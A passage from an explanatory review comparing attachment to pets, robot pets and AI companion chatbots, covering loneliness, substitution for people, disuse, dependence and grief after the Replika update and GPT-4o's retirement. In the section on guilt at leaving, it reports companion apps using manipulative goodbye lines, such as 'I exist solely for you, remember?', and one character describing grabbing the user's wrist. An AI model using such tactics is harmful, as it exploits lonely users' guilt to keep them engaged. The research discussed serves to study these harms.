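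The evidence that loneliness comes first is therefore stronger, because it appeared on both measures. The evidence that chatbots isolate people comes from a single question, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory. Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* suggests that the results differ because a general sense of connection is more stable and so harder to change. Participants who reported a breakup, house move or other major event did not go on to use chatbots more, so these events don't seem to explain the link, though a slowly worsening depression still could.

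### Replika users on Reddit and in a trial

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), a study led by Aalto University in Finland, used Reddit posts to follow people for longer. It compared 1,984 people who had mentioned using Replika with two groups of similar Reddit users, one that had engaged with other AI and one that had not. It covered the year before and the year after the first mention of Replika. Software trained on posts from forums about loneliness, depression and suicide estimated how often each person's posts resembled the posts in those forums.

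Replika users' posts showed 106% and 63% more loneliness than those of the two control groups, though the effect sizes were small (0.19 and 0.14). The paper's average changes suggest that loneliness barely changed in Replika users' posts (0.03) but fell in the control groups' (−0.47 and −0.30), so most of the gap would come from the control groups getting less lonely. The results for suicidal language were more worrying because it increased among Replika users themselves, though the effect sizes were again below 0.2.

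The researchers matched people partly on how lonely their earlier posts were, which could produce such a gap even if Replika had no effect. Suppose two people wrote equally lonely posts last year, one after a bad few months and the other after ten years of loneliness. The first is likely to recover, and the second is more likely to try Replika. The researchers checked that the groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

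Replika users showed little sign of withdrawing from Reddit. They posted about as often as people in the control group without AI, and more often than those in the other group. Their posts can't show whether they saw fewer people in person. The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions. Some had practised difficult conversations with a chatbot before having them with a person. Others had found human company more of an effort since they started using one. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that support from AI "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships".

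Randomised trials avoid the problem that people who choose Replika may differ from those who don't. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. In the four-week ChatGPT experiment by Fang and colleagues, none of the assigned ways of using the chatbot had a significant effect on how much people socialised. But ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for friends, so these trials can't show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot for three hours a day.

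In the trial, people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their human relationships, but the researchers scored impact by how far an answer was from neutral, in either direction. Someone who said Replika had clearly helped her friendships would get the same score as someone who said it had clearly harmed them. People who wanted company more also tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike. Together, these results suggest that lonely, hopeful users are more affected by a companion, but not that it pulls them away from people.

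### Does substitution mark the risk for AI?

The pet studies suggest that attachment is a poor warning sign and that substitution for people may be a better one. We can't infer much about how someone is doing from a strong bond with a dog, and the same seems to be at least loosely true of a chatbot. Replika users can rate themselves closer to the app than to most of their friends, but the ratings don't measure whether those friendships have changed.

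The evidence that AI replaces human contact is in one respect better than it is for pets. Pet studies mostly measured substitution by whether people agreed with statements about an animal, while two AI trials found changes in actual contact with people. The French trial found more dinners alone, and Americans who gave up AI for two weeks had more contact in person. Few of those Americans seemed to have any bond with AI, so it may replace human contact even without attachment. Unlike a dog, AI can answer questions, so it leaves people fewer reasons to call each other.

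Substitution doesn't always harm people either. Someone who talks to a chatbot instead of phoning a cruel former partner is probably better off. And some conversations with AI don't replace conversations with people. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment, also by Dunn and colleagues, in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something unrelated.

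It is less clear that attachment to AI is harmless. None of these studies tracked the strength of the bond, time spent with people and wellbeing together over a long period, so they can't show whether strongly attached users do worse when their social lives stay the same. Attachment may also lead people to substitute AI for human company. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which AI companions improved people's mental health but weakened their offline relationships, and both effects were stronger with augmented reality than with plain text. If more vivid companions also create stronger bonds, attachment could increase both the mental health benefits and the harm to relationships.

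If a user has friends and family, it is still more useful to ask whether she has stopped doing things with other people that she would want to keep doing than to ask how fond she is of the chatbot. A relative could probably tell whether she has stopped, even without knowing how she feels about the chatbot.

### Someone with no one else to talk to

The substitution test is much harder to apply to someone who has no one. A 74-year-old man who has outlived his wife and most of his friends might talk to a chatbot for two hours every evening. He has no people for it to replace, so by this test he is in no danger, however attached he becomes.

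Faunalytics' *An Examination Of The Potential Role Of Companion Animal Ownership* describes a Canadian study in which dog owners with plenty of human support were less lonely than people without pets. Among owners with little support, those who were more attached to their pets had worse psychological health. Among people who lived alone, neither having a pet nor being attached to it predicted loneliness. Unhappy owners may have become more attached to their pets, but the study gives no reason to think that a strong bond made up for a lack of human company.

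The Character.AI research does not show that companionship use makes up for having few friends, although the intense users with small networks were better off than the light users. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. She also says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people. Most of the trials recruited people who weren't especially isolated.

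A chatbot that encourages its user to seek out other people may not help much either, because the user may have no one to turn to. One man in the Aalto interviews said his chatbot had advised him to look for company, "but then there was no one with me".

Counting the 74-year-old man's contact with people would miss any harm, because that contact is already close to zero. The harm would be in the chances for contact he passes up. If a neighbour asks him to lunch and he goes, then tells the chatbot about it afterwards, the chatbot is filling hours that would otherwise be empty. If he declines because the chatbot is easier company, it has begun to replace people he might have got to know. A study of people like him would need to record invitations, unanswered calls and clubs they thought of joining, as well as hours spent with others. It could randomly assign some to a chatbot and others to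 a weekly call from a volunteer, then check six months later who had accepted invitations.

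## What keeps people using a companion and what makes them stop

People can't be dependent on a companion they have stopped using. A robot that goes into a cupboard after three weeks can't keep making its owner lose sleep or friends. Any forecast of dependence on AI companions therefore needs an estimate of how many people will still be using them in a year. People stay with dogs, robot pets and chatbots for quite different reasons, and they often stop using robot pets.

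### A dog needs feeding

An owner who has lost interest in her dog still has to feed it, walk it and pay the vet because the dog would suffer if she stopped, so years of daily contact aren't in themselves a sign of dependence. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* cites research on people with chronic diseases who had rearranged their day around looking after a pet. Caring for the pet often prompted them to exercise or go to social events.

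A dog's needs also limit how long its owner can interact with it. It goes to sleep after its meal and walk, and it may well wander off after an hour of stroking. Most workplaces won't admit dogs. Few owners could spend five hours a night absorbed in a dog, the way someone can typing to a chatbot.

Robot pets don't need the care that real pets do. Hudson, Ungar and colleagues (2020), in *Robotic Pet Use Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, interviewed 20 older Americans who had received a Joy for All cat or dog, an animatronic pet that purrs or barks and costs $110 to $130. Some liked the idea of a pet without food and vet bills, and a few lived where they couldn't keep a real one. But ignoring a robot pet does it no harm, so nothing brings its owner back on days when she doesn't feel like using it.

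### Robots that people stopped using

The novelty effect is use or benefit that comes from newness and fades with familiarity. The most detailed record of it in people's homes is *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2018). The researchers gave 21 households Karotz, a rabbit-shaped robot 30 cm tall that read out the news and weather, gave reminders and said random phrases. They held interviews with one person from each household over six months and sorted the answers by topic.

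| Time since the robot arrived | People interviewed | Remarks about exploring what it could do | Remarks about emotional attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 21 | 13% | 0% |
| Two weeks | 18 | 21% | 1% |
| One month | 17 | 15% | 2% |
| Two months | 13 | 7% | 2% |
| Six months | 7 | 1% | 8% |

People who rejected the robot left the study, so the number of interviews roughly tracks how many people were still using it, though some may have left for other reasons. By two months the novelty had worn off, and people had found their favourite functions and barely noticed the robot. At six months a student said it was more like a toy and "at a certain point it becomes boring".

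The last column, however, shows that the seven people who stayed made about 15 remarks about attachment at six months, compared with about seven remarks from 13 people at two months. By six months, most of the seven valued the robot's company more than its usefulness. They may have been people who would grow fond of any robot, but their fondness took months to appear.

The wider project placed 70 robots in homes. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), de Graaf and her colleagues concluded that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use for people to adopt it, and useful for them to keep using it. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016) also lists enjoyment and a sense of the robot's social presence among the factors in long-term acceptance, which fits the seven better.

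Children lose interest faster. The University of Amsterdam's *Social robots and children* (2022) describes research by Chiara de Jong, who lent 321 children a small robot called Cozmo for eight weeks and let them use it as much or as little as they liked. Nearly 30% used it consistently, according to questionnaires and data from the robot. Most of the others stopped after two weeks or picked it up only every few weeks. De Jong puts this down mainly to lack of motivation and competition from other toys and devices, not to the novelty wearing off. These explanations are hard to separate, since a child who is bored with the robot is also more likely to reach for a tablet.

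Children can feed the robot Cozmo and give it attention, but the chance to look after it evidently wasn't enough to keep most of them using it. However, Cozmo can't prompt a child for care until the child switches it on.

People may keep using a robot longer if it has a job to do. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) presents the records of one fairly typical family, whose use of the robot fell as the newness wore off, though it fell less for the core activities than for the jokes and dances.

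Studies of Joy for All robot pets have more favourable results. Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, gave the cats and dogs to eight care homes in Cornwall, four of which had them for eight months. They report sustained use and no novelty effect. However, staff decided when to bring the pets out, and many residents had dementia and may not have remembered the last time they saw one. Staff kept diaries for only the first four months, so the evidence for later months comes from telephone interviews at the end, after a pandemic lockdown in which residents had little else to do.

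The evidence from private homes is less clear. In *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults' Acceptance of Robot Companions* (2021), 19 people in independent or assisted living kept a Joy for All pet for six months and liked it as much at the end as at the start. They weren't very lonely to begin with, and their loneliness didn't fall.

Only 277 of the 3,937 older people who had reported being lonely, or about 7%, agreed to take part in the programme that Hudson and colleagues studied. Participants got automated phone calls twice a week for four weeks reminding them to interact with the pet. Some cuddled it, slept beside it and refused to lend it to friends. Others left it on the sofa, patted it on the way past, and said they did even this because they had promised to take part. The more enthusiastic participants tended to have fewer social connections.

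*Reducing loneliness and improving well-being among older adults with animatronic pets* (2021) reports that loneliness fell in a similar programme, but only 48% of participants completed the third survey. People who had stopped using the pet were probably less likely to answer, and the study had no control group.

Some robots stay in the house after people stop using them. *The robot that stayed* describes families who kept a retired reading robot partly out of emotional attachment. Keeping a robot on a shelf because it reminds you of your daughter at seven is attachment, but it can't be dependence because you no longer use the robot.

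Few researchers have deliberately taken a robot away from its users. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) randomly assigned autistic children either to keep a home robot for eight weeks or to have their parents hide it. All 18 families in the analysis who hid the robot reported that it stayed out of reach throughout. *Beyond Usability* (2026), which studied a similar eight-week withdrawal, found that children who kept the robot became less anxious, while several of those who lost it started more interactions with people. These samples are small, and parents kept the robot away from the children, whereas an adult with a companion app on her phone has to stop herself from using it.

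### What a chatbot has that a robot rabbit lacks

Karotz eventually stopped surprising its users. A chatbot built on a large language model has no fixed set of functions to exhaust, because it can talk about whatever happened to its user that day. It also runs on the phone, the sort of device Cozmo had to compete with.

A companion app's memory also makes it harder to leave. An owner loses little by replacing a robot pet with a new one, but a companion app may hold two years of conversations. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that memory limits, subscriptions and model changes can turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence. They recommend that users be able to take their data with them when they leave.

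Companies that run companion apps have a financial reason to discourage users from leaving. De Freitas points out that makers of social robots like Cozmo earn most of their income from selling the robot, whereas companion apps typically make money from continued engagement. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* notes that the makers of XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. The paper compares serving a user's immediate wishes to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. It adds that relationships with AI companions have no natural endpoint.

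Familiarity may also work differently with a chatbot than with Karotz, where it ended in boredom for some people. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 people who already used AI companions, then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot with no particular personality. At first people saw it quite differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge.

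All participants in that study already had a companion, so it can't show how a newcomer gets attached. But it suggests that people bring part of the relationship with them, so someone who gives up Replika may soon treat another chatbot in much the same way.

People do stop using AI companions, but the data on how many are poor. In the year-long survey of Character.AI users, about three-quarters of those who answered again (331 of 439) were still using chatbots. That is a much higher share than for Karotz after six months, but the Character.AI users had chosen the service themselves, and most of the original sample did not answer again. Published figures for Replika range from 2.5 million users, the number De Freitas gives, to over 30 million. If the larger number counts everyone who ever signed up and the smaller one counts current users, about eleven in twelve have left. That is only a guess,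 because the numbers may also differ in date or definition.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI measured dependence directly. Over 28 days, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The team randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating with three kinds of topic. People typed, spoke to a neutral and professional voice, or spoke to a more expressive one. They talked about anything they liked, about a daily personal prompt such as what they were most grateful for, or about an impersonal one such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

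The assigned conditions made no significant difference to loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to spend longer with the chatbot did worse on all four, whichever condition they were in.

The trial doesn't establish that more use causes more dependence, because participants chose how long they used ChatGPT. Someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot will talk to it for longer, and something else may explain both the longer use and the dependence. People who had used companion apps before the trial were more dependent on ChatGPT at the end, and so were people who trusted it more.

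The researchers adjusted for each person's starting score, which helps, but they first measured dependence after a week of use. They therefore can't distinguish people who were already inclined to rely on a chatbot from people who changed during that first week.

The trial offers a rough test of whether spending more time with a chatbot causes dependence. People randomly assigned to type spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and those assigned to the expressive voice spent 6.16 minutes, over 40% more. If the extra minutes caused dependence, the expressive-voice group should have ended up more dependent, but it was not significantly so. This is weak evidence, because less than two extra minutes a day may be too little to matter, and speaking may differ from typing in other ways that offset the time.

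The first version of the paper, dated March 2025, summarised the results differently. Its abstract reported that voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots for loneliness and dependence, that this advantage shrank with heavy use, and that personal topics slightly increased loneliness. Those comparisons adjusted for how long each person had used the chatbot, which can produce a difference where none exists.

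Six minutes a day was ordinary for someone with the expressive voice but long for someone typing, so a person who typed that long was probably unusually keen. If keen people are more prone to dependence, comparing typists and voice users who spent the same amount of time will make typing look harmful even if it isn't. Anyone who cites this trial to show that a voice protects users, or that personal topics make them lonelier, is relying on the earlier summary.

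A trial that assigned the amount of use could settle whether heavy use makes people dependent, but asking people to spend three hours a day with a companion would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead pay a random half of heavy users to cut down for a month, then let everyone use the companion as much as they like and see who goes back to heavy use.

### Signs of addiction in Reddit posts

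Most people in the MIT and OpenAI trial used the chatbot for little more than the requested five minutes a day. Studies of online forums include much heavier users.

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and extracted 8,207 accounts of people interacting with one. They sorted the companions into ten roles, including soulmate, romantic partner, coach, guardian and philosopher. They also matched the harms people described to six signs of behavioural addiction from psychologist Mark Griffiths's model.

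AI romantic partners were often associated with mood modification (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to the user's life, such as damage to relationships or personal goals, was more common with AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

Not all of the study's signs of addiction indicate dependence. Mood modification means using the companion to manage one's feelings, which people do with any safe haven, including a dog. The study replaces Griffiths's "tolerance", a need for more and more, with "attachment to chatbot", so a strong bond counts as a symptom. Life disruption is much closer to dependence because it involves harm. If the pattern is right, a man who is in love with a chatbot may be at less risk than a woman who consults an AI coach before every decision and has fallen out with her husband over it.

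The evidence for that pattern is weak, though. Agarwal and colleagues inferred the signs from people's posts and did not diagnose anyone. Over 60% of the posts came from the Replika forum, and they took only popular posts from the much larger Character.AI forum, a choice that may favour dramatic stories.

To study teenagers, Namvarpour and colleagues started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities and kept those containing words that suggested attachment, distress, overuse or attempts at recovery. A language model then picked out posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17. In a check on 1,000 posts, the model was right for about 95% of the posts it attributed to teenagers, but it missed about a quarter of teenagers' posts. The final set contained 17,053 quotations from 3,523 authors.

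Some of these users said the chatbot comforted them or let them rehearse difficult conversations. Others described difficulty with school, losing contact with friends and depending on the chatbot. The search was designed to find overuse, so the posts can't show how common it is. They are better evidence of what overuse is like, including the guilt users feel towards software they know has no feelings.

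### Feeling needed

That guilt is hard to explain if people use companions only for comfort. De Freitas proposes a second route to dependence besides attachment, through what psychologists call the caregiving system, which leads people to comfort someone who seems distressed. A father gets up at night when his baby cries, even if he doesn't enjoy it. Similarly, a user who feels that her companion will be lonely without her may go back to the app even though it no longer cheers her up.

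People can become attached to very simple machines. Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, died if their owners neglected them, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites a report that children were distressed when this happened. Some well-raised Tamagotchis instead found a partner and moved away. The paper suggests that a similar happy ending could make it easier to stop using an AI companion.

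Guilt doesn't always keep people using a machine. The MIT Media Lab's *Mixed Method Long Term Robot Usage*, a study of older adults who hosted a social robot for one to twelve months, lists guilt among the experiences that affected whether they used it. One Replika user, quoted in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, wrote on Reddit of feeling "negligent" for creating a companion whose existence depended on their attention. The user hadn't spoken to it in the day or so since having that thought, because facing it had become uncomfortable. Other Replika users describe guilt and shame about deleting or neglecting an account, and some say the companion told them it was hurt or afraid.

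Feeling needed can also be good for people. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student trial of the chatbot Sam, thought Sam might have failed to relieve loneliness because students had no chance to support it. A companion with simulated needs would give them that chance. But a dog's needs are real and limited, while a company can set simulated needs at whatever level keeps people paying.

Pets, like AI companions, can engage both the attachment system and the caregiving system. Many owners rely on a dog for support and also look after it. De Freitas writes that AI companions "uniquely" engage both systems, but his own table of features lists pets and humans as eliciting care. AI companions differ from pets in that a business can decide when they should seem upset.

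### Guilt at the moment of leaving

De Freitas's best evidence for this is an audit of how five major companion platforms respond when users say goodbye. All five used what he calls emotional manipulation tactics. Some companions made the user feel guilty, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" One character described grabbing the user's wrist to stop them leaving. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* adds that some replies played on the fear of missing out. In an experiment with members of the public, the tactics significantly increased engagement.

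Dogs whine when their owners pick up the car keys, so awkward goodbyes predate AI companions. But no one benefits from a dog's whining once its owner has gone to work, whereas an app's makers may judge it by figures that rise when a user stays for another ten minutes.

The experiment shows that such replies can delay a goodbye, but this doesn't mean that people come back the next day or find it harder to quit. Staying to tell a chatbot that it is being creepy also counts as engagement, and someone who does so may delete the app that evening. Because the experiment used the general public, it provides little evidence about users who have talked to the same companion every night for a year.

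De Freitas predicts that, in experiments that vary how attached people are to a companion, guilt tactics will work better on those who are more attached. He also expects feelings of responsibility and guilt to explain part of the link between using a companion and seeing less of other people, even after accounting for how much comfort the user gets from it. He cites no test of either prediction, and none of the studies discussed here tested them.

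The prediction about attachment would be fairly easy to test. For two weeks, researchers could give half the participants a companion that remembers them and exchanges confidences with them, and the other half one that starts afresh each day. At the last goodbye, half of each group would get a plain farewell and the other half one designed to make them feel guilty. De Freitas would be right if the guilt-inducing farewell prolonged the conversation more for people whose companion remembered them than for the others.

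Testing the prediction about guilt and social contact is harder. A survey might find that users who feel responsible for their companion see fewer friends, but people with few friends may also be readier to feel responsible for a chatbot. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who thought the chatbot was affected by their emotions and shared them ended up slightly more dependent on it. That fits the theory, but it came from an exploratory analysis and, like the survey, leaves the direction of cause unclear. A more convincing test would randomly vary how needy the companion is and then count how often people go out.

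### What abandoned robots predict

The robot studies are a fair guide on one point, that many people who try a companion don't keep using it. Plenty of people will likewise download a chatbot companion, play with it for a fortnight and forget about it. Studies that recruit only current users miss these people, so they will overestimate how attached the average person who tries these apps becomes.

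Studies of robots are a weaker guide to how many people will keep using AI companions. Most households gave up on Karotz, but a robot rabbit that reads out the weather becomes dull for reasons that don't apply to a chatbot. A robot that a child must switch on also differs from an app that can send a message first. To predict that people will tire of AI companions because they tired of robots, we would need evidence that chatbots become dull in the same way, and the survey of Character.AI users suggests they don't.

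The robot studies were also too small to reveal a rare problem. If 2% of Karotz's users had been prone to dependence, a study of 21 households would have had about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. De Freitas puts Character.AI's active users at 28 million. If 2% of them became dependent, that would be 560,000 people.

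## Grief for pets, broken robots and discontinued chatbots

People often lose a companion they meant to keep. A dog dies, a robot breaks, or a company rewrites a chatbot or shuts it down. Distress at separation is one of the four markers of attachment, and it can follow any of these losses, so it allows the most direct comparison between them. But someone who cries over losing a chatbot can be mistaken for someone who was dependent on it.

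### Prolonged grief after a pet's death

Psychiatrists diagnose prolonged grief disorder when someone still longs for a dead person, or can't stop thinking about them, many months after the death and can't function properly as a result. The two main diagnostic manuals allow the diagnosis only after a human death. Hyland (2026) asked in *No pets allowed* whether people develop the same symptoms after losing a pet.

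In March 2024 he surveyed 975 adults in the United Kingdom, whom a survey company selected to match the population by age, sex, nation and income. They listed the deaths they had experienced, chose the most distressing one, and answered questions about their grief over the past week. Anyone who reported a symptom then had to confirm that it was severe. For longing, that meant an intense and painful desire to be with the deceased almost every day. To meet the criteria, people also had to report that the death happened more than six months earlier and that their grief caused problems in daily life.

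About a third of respondents had lost a beloved pet. Among those who had also lost a person, 21% said the pet's death was more distressing.

| Most distressing loss | Share who met the criteria |
|---|---|
| Child | 21.3% |
| Parent | 11.2% |
| Partner | 9.1% |
| Sibling | 8.9% |
| Other family member | 8.3% |
| Close friend | 7.8% |
| Pet | 7.5% |

*Neurobiology of Pet Loss Grief* (Ngo, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives the 7.5% figure for pets as the rate among people whose pet has died, but it covers only those who called the pet's death their worst loss. There were at most about 84 of them, so 7.5% is about six people. Six out of all 318 people who had lost a pet is about 2%, though that leaves out anyone who was still grieving badly for a pet but named a person as their worst loss. With so few cases, the true rate among people whose worst loss was a pet could plausibly be anywhere from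 3% to 15%. The study therefore can't show that losing a pet is about as risky as losing a partner.

Hyland also estimates that pet deaths account for 8.1% of all cases of the disorder. The estimate assumes that pet deaths caused the 27% higher risk he found among people who had lost a pet. That difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from 16% lower risk to 93% higher. The criteria also require grief beyond what is normal in the person's culture, and Hyland, like earlier researchers, included people who answered "I don't know". This adds more uncertainty for pets than for people, because many people have no clear idea how much grief for a cat is normal.

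Even so, the study gives good evidence that a small number of owners have symptoms that would qualify for a diagnosis if the dead companion had been human. Hyland calls the exclusion of pets from the diagnosis "callous".

### Hungarian households that lost a pet

The Hungarian panel, which surveyed the same people three times in 2020, also recorded 75 households that lost a pet. None of the nine measures of wellbeing changed significantly in these households, though Mokos and colleagues had expected a decline.

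A "loss" in this study meant that the household no longer had a pet, so it included animals that people had given away or abandoned. Seventeen of the 75 had owned the pet only briefly. Only 11 people lived alone and so were almost certainly the main carer. The survey asked about the past week, so someone whose cat died in June might have felt much better by late September.

The result doesn't contradict Hyland's. If about 2% of bereaved owners develop prolonged grief, a group of 75 would include one or two, and their answers would barely change the average. Many others may have been very sad for a few weeks between surveys.

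### Funerals for robot dogs

Sony stopped making its robot dog AIBO in 2006 and stopped repairing it in 2014. Some Japanese owners then held funerals for their robots. Buddhist priests conducted services at a temple near Tokyo, and engineers took parts from the broken robots to repair others. *Abrupt Termination* cites the technology ethicist Casey Fiesler, who points to these funerals as evidence that grief over technology is not new.

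Funerals for AIBO robots may express gratitude more than sorrow, since Japanese temples also hold services for old dolls and worn-out sewing needles. They are therefore weaker evidence of grief than they seem. None of the robot studies discussed here measured how the owners felt in the months after the funerals.

Moxie, a talking robot for children, is a closer parallel to AI companions. Its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after a funding round fell through. Moxie depended on the company's servers, so children were about to lose a robot that wasn't broken. Parents posted videos of their children crying at the news. Embodied later released software that let technically skilled owners keep the robot running from their own computers. The videos show that some children were upset, but not how common this was, because parents are unlikely to film a child who doesn't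 react.

### When Replika changed

In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

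In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used software to classify the mood of 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141. Much of the increase came from people posting more, as total posts rose from 93 a day to 374, but the negative share also grew, from about 25% to about 38%. The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal of erotic roleplay is very likely the cause.

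Negative posts don't necessarily express grief. The researchers read 100 of the posts the software had classified as sad, and 40 linked the sadness to the complete loss of the companion. If those 100 are typical, about 17 of the 374 daily posts after the update, or one in twenty, mourned the loss of a companion. Posts that matched a list of phrases about mental health, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, and posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321.

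Some customers were therefore grieving, many more were annoyed, and some were no doubt both. The posts also can't show how long the grief lasted, because the data end after less than four weeks. In late March the company let users who had signed up before February restore the earlier version, so nobody could have met the six-month requirement for prolonged grief over this update.

### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

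In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, quotes a user who wrote, "I am grieving because they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5." Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* describes Chinese users who cried all day or lost their appetite.

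Users also protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts and found that users experienced the loss as people grieve for a dead friend, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. The posts came from people who cared enough to join a protest, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again, then retired it for good in February 2026 with two weeks' notice.

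The published version of the Replika research, *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 and compares the two events. According to De Freitas's summary, both updates provoked a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language that suggested poor mental health, and more often described their companion as completely lost. On both services, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

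Attachment theory would predict this, since more Replika users treat the software as a partner. But the updates also differed. Replika's companions began rejecting their users' advances, while ChatGPT only began to converse differently and, to some people, more coldly. A Replika user might have been hurt as much by the rejection as by the loss.

### Expected grief

Forum posts only show the views of people who chose to post. Researchers can use surveys to ask everyone in a sample the same question, but so far they have mostly asked people to imagine a loss.

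De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their companion no longer existed, and to do the same for a pet and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. People rated how far they agreed that they would mourn each loss and that life would have less meaning without it. Agreement averaged 75 on a 100-point scale for a pet, 64 for Replika and 47 for a brand. Separate questions about disappointment and frustration didn't distinguish Replika from other technologies in the same way. People expected to be just as disappointed about losing a favourite app.

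Few people would mourn a favourite brand, yet losing one scored 47, so a score near 50 may express little more than regret. Replika's 64 is 17 points above a brand and 11 points below a pet. The participants were also unusually committed, since the researchers recruited them through Replika's official forums with the help of the company's chief executive, and about half called their companion a partner.

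In a separate survey, 101 users rated themselves closer to Replika than to anyone but close family. They ranked it in the same place for support and satisfaction, but felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands. The researchers suggest that the participants may have been more reclusive than average. For some, Replika may have ranked so high partly because their human relationships ranked low.

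People can also mispredict their grief. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people often overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect them. Nearly all of the 120 users had owned a pet, so many could probably remember a pet's death, but few could have remembered a chatbot ceasing to exist. Their rating for Replika is therefore more of a guess, and it could be too low as well as too high, because people don't always know how much they rely on something until they lose it.

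| Kind of evidence | Pets | AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected grief | 75 out of 100 among Replika users | 64 out of 100 among the same users |
| Expressed grief | Not compared here | About one Replika forum post in twenty after the update |
| Diagnostic criteria for prolonged grief | Met by 7.5% of people whose worst loss was a pet | No data |

Researchers could fill the last cell by giving Hyland's questionnaire to people who used GPT-4o as a companion until its retirement, now that more than six months have passed. They would need to recruit from ChatGPT users in general rather than from the protesters.

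### Foreseen, final and shared

A dog's owner usually knows from the start that she will probably outlive it. Its death is final, and her family has often lost it too. When a chatbot is discontinued, its user may not have expected to lose it, the loss may not be final, and her family may not share it.

Replika's users got no warning. GPT-4o's users had two weeks' warning before its final retirement, but many still mourned. A dog's illness or old age gives its owner time to adjust, though even a long warning evidently doesn't prevent grief.

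Grief researchers use the term "ambiguous loss" when someone is neither fully present nor fully gone, as with a relative who has dementia. An updated AI companion fits this description because it keeps its name and may keep its memories but seems like a stranger. Some users tried to rebuild their old companion on GPT-5, and one reported that GPT-5 itself had said it was not the same.

Ngo and colleagues write that other people often dismiss grief for a pet as an overreaction, and that norms of emotional restraint may also make it harder for owners in Korea to show it. People grieving for a chatbot probably get even less sympathy, at least offline. But thousands of people can lose the same companion on the same day and mourn together online. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, its users organised digital funerals.

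A company may also keep a chatbot running indefinitely, in which case a user who wants to stop has to cause the loss herself. Pet owners face a similar choice when they decide whether to have a sick animal put down, and *No pets allowed* notes that this decision can affect how they grieve.

### Designing an ending

In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied how AI relationships end and how companies could end them better. In a random sample of 500 posts from five Reddit communities, 10% discussed the end or disruption of a relationship with an AI. The paper's introduction mentions over 80,000 such posts, which appears to be 10% of all 830,448 posts retrieved. But most of the retrieved posts were deleted or empty, and 10% of the 307,717 readable ones would be about 31,000.

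People who thought of their companion as more human tended to describe more intense grief. Those who believed the change could be undone often got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. People who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure.

People who chose to leave may already have been losing interest, so the pattern among them doesn't show that choosing brings closure. The paper opens with a counterexample, a married man who had spent more and more time role-playing as a prince with a female knight who protected him. He deleted the app for the sake of his family and wrote, "Now I feel empty."

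The finding about attempts to fix a companion seems to conflict with an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, who asked 320 AI companion users to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return to the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Companion behaves as before | 8 | 16 |
| Companion becomes cold and rejects the user | 51 | 39 |

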